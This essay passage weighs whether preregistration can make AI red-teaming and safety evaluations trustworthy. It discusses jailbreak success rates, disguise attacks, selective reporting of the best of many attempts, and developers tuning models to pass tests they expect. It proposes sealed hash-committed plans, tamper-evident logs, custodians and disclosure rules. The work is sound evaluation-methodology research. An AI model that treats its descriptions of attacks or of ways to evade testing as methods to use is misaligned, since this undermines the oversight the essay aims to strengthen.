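Some psychologists think that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject both a strong claim, that preregistration fixes statistical problems such as the error rate across many tests, and a weak one, that it nudges people to think harder about their theories and methods. They argue that how much we can learn from a statistical test depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that better statistics do little if the match is poor. They also see little reason to expect that filling in a plan will improve anyone's theory.

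Two of them, Donkin and Szollosi, expand on this in *Unpacking the Disagreement*. Suppose someone finds a strong correlation between two columns of a dataset with no labels. The statistics imply that the correlation would probably appear again in another random sample from the same population. But without a theory, nobody can say what the population is or whether anyone can sample from it.

Preregistration does not fix a serious problem with attack success rates, which is that they may not generalize beyond the requests and model version tested. HarmBench's 400 requests are not a random sample of what criminals ask for, and nobody knows how to draw one. A researcher could preregister a test on the request for dating-app tips that one study counted as harmful, follow her plan perfectly, and learn nothing about safety. She would also need a reason to expect a result from the March version of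 a model to hold for the June version.

Donkin and Szollosi add that researchers' preferences affect which questions they ask and how they design their studies, before they file a plan. A developer could likewise register only tests it expects its model to pass.

The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers had criticised an earlier draft, called "Preregistration is redundant, at best". Donkin and Szollosi quote his reply that preregistration doesn't solve every problem but does stop researchers from unwittingly biasing results towards a favourite hypothesis. He also thought their reasoning would condemn almost any good method. For example, a bad experiment can still use counterbalancing, which means varying the order in which people see the experiment's conditions. They answered that a study may be bad because it lacks counterbalancing, but not because it lacks preregistration.

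Others accepted part of the criticism. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which applies behavioural research to policy, agreed in its response that its applications are only as good as the theories behind them. *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, describes an example, a preregistered study of whether seeing inequality affects public support for redistribution. The result was the opposite of what the study's theory predicted and was consistent with noise, but the researchers still published it as real-world evidence.

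By contrast, SIPS's *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025), a psychology conference talk, defends preregistration even when the theory is strong. Few readers have the skill or time to judge whether a theory is strong enough that its predictions are clear without being written down in advance, so a dated prediction is useful to them.

For safety scores, the objection shows that registration is not enough, but not that it is useless. The researcher who reports the best of her 20 disguises will overstate its success rate however good her theory is. Donkin and Szollosi would have her report everything she observed, and they think it doesn't matter when she thought of her explanation. If she did report all 20 results, readers could allow for the selection without a plan. The disagreement is then about whether researchers can be trusted to report everything when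 nobody knows what they set out to do. Donkin and Szollosi think they will if someone explains why it matters, but in medicine, investigators left planned outcomes out of their reports even when the plans were public.

### Models that change and plans that leak

Reviewing a study before the experiment takes time, and the model may change before the review ends. A company can replace a model in less time than the 2021 NeurIPS workshop allowed between proposal and final paper. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that researchers often need lasting access to a fixed version of a model, which companies rarely provide.

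The objection that preregistration causes delay applies more to registered reports than to ordinary preregistration. The Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research* makes this distinction for studies prompted by a fire or a flood, which can't wait for reviewers. A red-teamer can file an ordinary preregistration, which needs no review, on the morning she starts testing.

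However, publishing that record can cause problems. Other people may learn to use a new attack if the plan describes it in detail. If the plan lists the test goals, the developer can train the model to refuse them. The developer can learn from even a vague plan that a test is coming, and could tighten its filters for a month. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies also have security reasons not to reveal how they test their own software.

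Outside testers also take a personal risk. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent research into most types of sensitive flaws, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. A researcher who publicly registered her name, the target model and a start date would in effect be announcing that she was about to break the rules. If the company closed her account halfway through, her registered study would have no result.

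Companies can test a model privately for as long as they like and then choose which results to publish. If registration were compulsory only for published papers, it would bind academics but leave out the tests that most decisions about releasing models depend on.

### Sealed plans

A researcher can commit to a plan while keeping it secret by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file and revealing the file later. She should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, so that a developer who guesses the wording of a short plan can't confirm the guess by hashing it.

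The obvious way to cheat is to seal many plans and reveal only one that worked. If a researcher sealed plans for 20 independent tests of attacks with no real advantage, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, she would have at least one false positive to reveal 64% of the time. A hash also doesn't show whether she ran the study before sealing the plan. Someone else therefore has to count the sealed plans or control access to the test.

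| Arrangement | Who can read the plan at first | Remaining weakness | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash published by the researcher | Nobody else | She seals many plans and reveals one | A registry that counts every plan she seals |
| Registry entry with delayed publication | Registry staff | She drops the study after a bad result | A public title, and automatic release of the plan |
| Independent custodian | The custodian | The custodian may favour whoever pays | A published hash, and funding from someone else |
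| Fast confidential review | A few reviewers | She starts before the review ends | Reviewers release the test goals only on approval |

Delayed publication is the easiest to arrange. The Open Science Framework already lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. A registry for red-teaming plans could use a similar default, with extensions for weaknesses that are still dangerous.

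For a company's own tests before release, depositing the plan with an outside custodian is better than publishing it immediately, because even the model's existence may be secret. The company could deposit the plan when testing begins, and the custodian could publish it, with dangerous details removed, when the model is released. If the company never releases the model, there is no public safety claim to check. The custodian would also need to know how many plans the company had deposited for that model and its variants.

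Fast review takes more work. The sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' paper points out that reviewers and researchers are the same people, so reviewing plans may save computing power but not working hours. The defender replies that commenting on a short plan is quick compared with writing up a whole study, and that reviewers who stay with a study save time when they read the final version. A week was enough for reviewers at the NeurIPS workshop. A small standing panel could probably work that quickly for a few important evaluations, but not for every jailbreak paper.

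### Lighter alternatives

A full log records every prompt, setting and score, including those from abandoned attempts. It doesn't require the researcher to predict anything, so it suits adaptive attacks. Readers can also use it to correct the result for the number of attempts. If the log behind the first stage-play study showed that the researcher had tried five disguises, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and her p-value of 0.047 would no longer be significant.

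To make a log hard to alter, a red-teamer can include in each entry the hash of the previous one and publish the latest hash every day. Anyone who later removed an entry would break the chain. But she could still send queries from a second account and not log them. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company could confirm how many queries she sent, but nobody could confirm this for a model she had downloaded.

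Reporting standards are less demanding than preregistration. STREAM, proposed in 2025, lists what developers should disclose about their evaluations in the reports they publish with new models, starting with chemical and biological tests. An *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes reporting tiers for safety evaluations in biology. Such standards make it easier to judge whether two results are comparable. But a developer can describe the chosen test completely and omit the tests it dropped, so a standard also needs to cover how many versions of the test there were.

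*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) comes closer to preregistration. It proposes scoring safety papers on several principles. To meet the one on full reporting, researchers have to specify their primary outcomes in advance and report failures and null results alongside successes. They also have to disclose any special access that an independent team would lack and, for some claims, keep records that would reveal tampering. Those who withhold material must list it, justify withholding it, explain how others might get access, and say when they will reconsider. A red team could then keep a working jailbreak secret while still reporting which judge it used and how many attempts it made.

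CSET reports that participants in its December 2024 workshop agreed that red teaming had no best practices. It suggests that NIST, the US standards agency, collect and publish some. It also suggests that a test of a model's safeguards should perhaps always include a version of the model without them, for comparison.

Independent replication is the best check on a lucky result. If another team tests the disguise that scored highest on new requests, its success rate should fall back to the true rate, whether or not either study was preregistered. Horton is right that it helps when experiments are easy to run, because a replication that would take a psychologist months may take a red-teamer a day. Someone still has to be paid to do it, and the replicators need the same version of the model.

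Outside testers also need permission to test. Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for the testing. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Legal protection doesn't by itself solve the problem of forking paths, but without it few outsiders could safely register a plan or repeat a company's test. A university that approved the accounts could also hold the sealed plans.

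### What anyone requires in late 2026

No major AI conference, government AI institute or regulator appears to require public preregistration for safety evaluations. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, noted that AI research venues did not require preregistration and called a mandate viable if venues and reviewers agreed. It also cited evidence that researchers who preregister recommend the practice but find that it can add stress and lengthen projects. In March 2026, Gringras wrote that no norms stopped researchers who test scaffolds from exploiting the many choices available to them.

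The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Neither law requires developers to publish their judge, number of tries and planned analysis before the test. NIST's guidance on managing AI risks is voluntary.

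According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers have published safety frameworks in which they promise to test their models for dangerous knowledge of biology. These frameworks fix the subject of the test in advance, but developers can still choose the prompts and the scoring after seeing some results.

Kaur argues for stricter rules before a disaster forces them. Regulators have begun to treat developers' evaluations as their main evidence, much as early drug approvals relied on small trials in which nobody had noticed harm. In Kaur's account, failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, led to the modern requirement for large preregistered trials. But while thalidomide led the United States to require controlled trials in 1962, the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov wasn't passed until 1997, and journal editors didn't insist on registration until 2005.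 The thalidomide case therefore supports better testing before a disaster more clearly than it supports registration.

At minimum, Vaccaro proposes that conferences and journals ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Reviewers would ask how many configurations the authors had tested, and would expect unregistered papers to include thorough robustness checks and to present their results as preliminary. Funders could go further and make registration a condition of a grant, as some already do for clinical trials.

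A conference could adopt the disclosure rule at its next deadline. A full mandate would be riskier, because economists' registrations made no detectable difference unless they came with a detailed plan, and nobody has the staff to read a detailed plan for every jailbreak paper. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (Nosek et al., 2019) adds that making decisions before an analysis takes practice. Most red-teamers have not had that practice. If thousands of authors had to register at once, many would probably file plans too vague to restrict them, and their papers would still be labeled "preregistered".

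The case for requiring preregistration is much stronger for the evaluations that a developer uses to justify releasing a model. These are few enough that someone could read every plan, and the developer has an obvious interest in the result. A regulator could ask for a sealed plan before testing starts and compare it with the published report, without making the attacks public or delaying the release.
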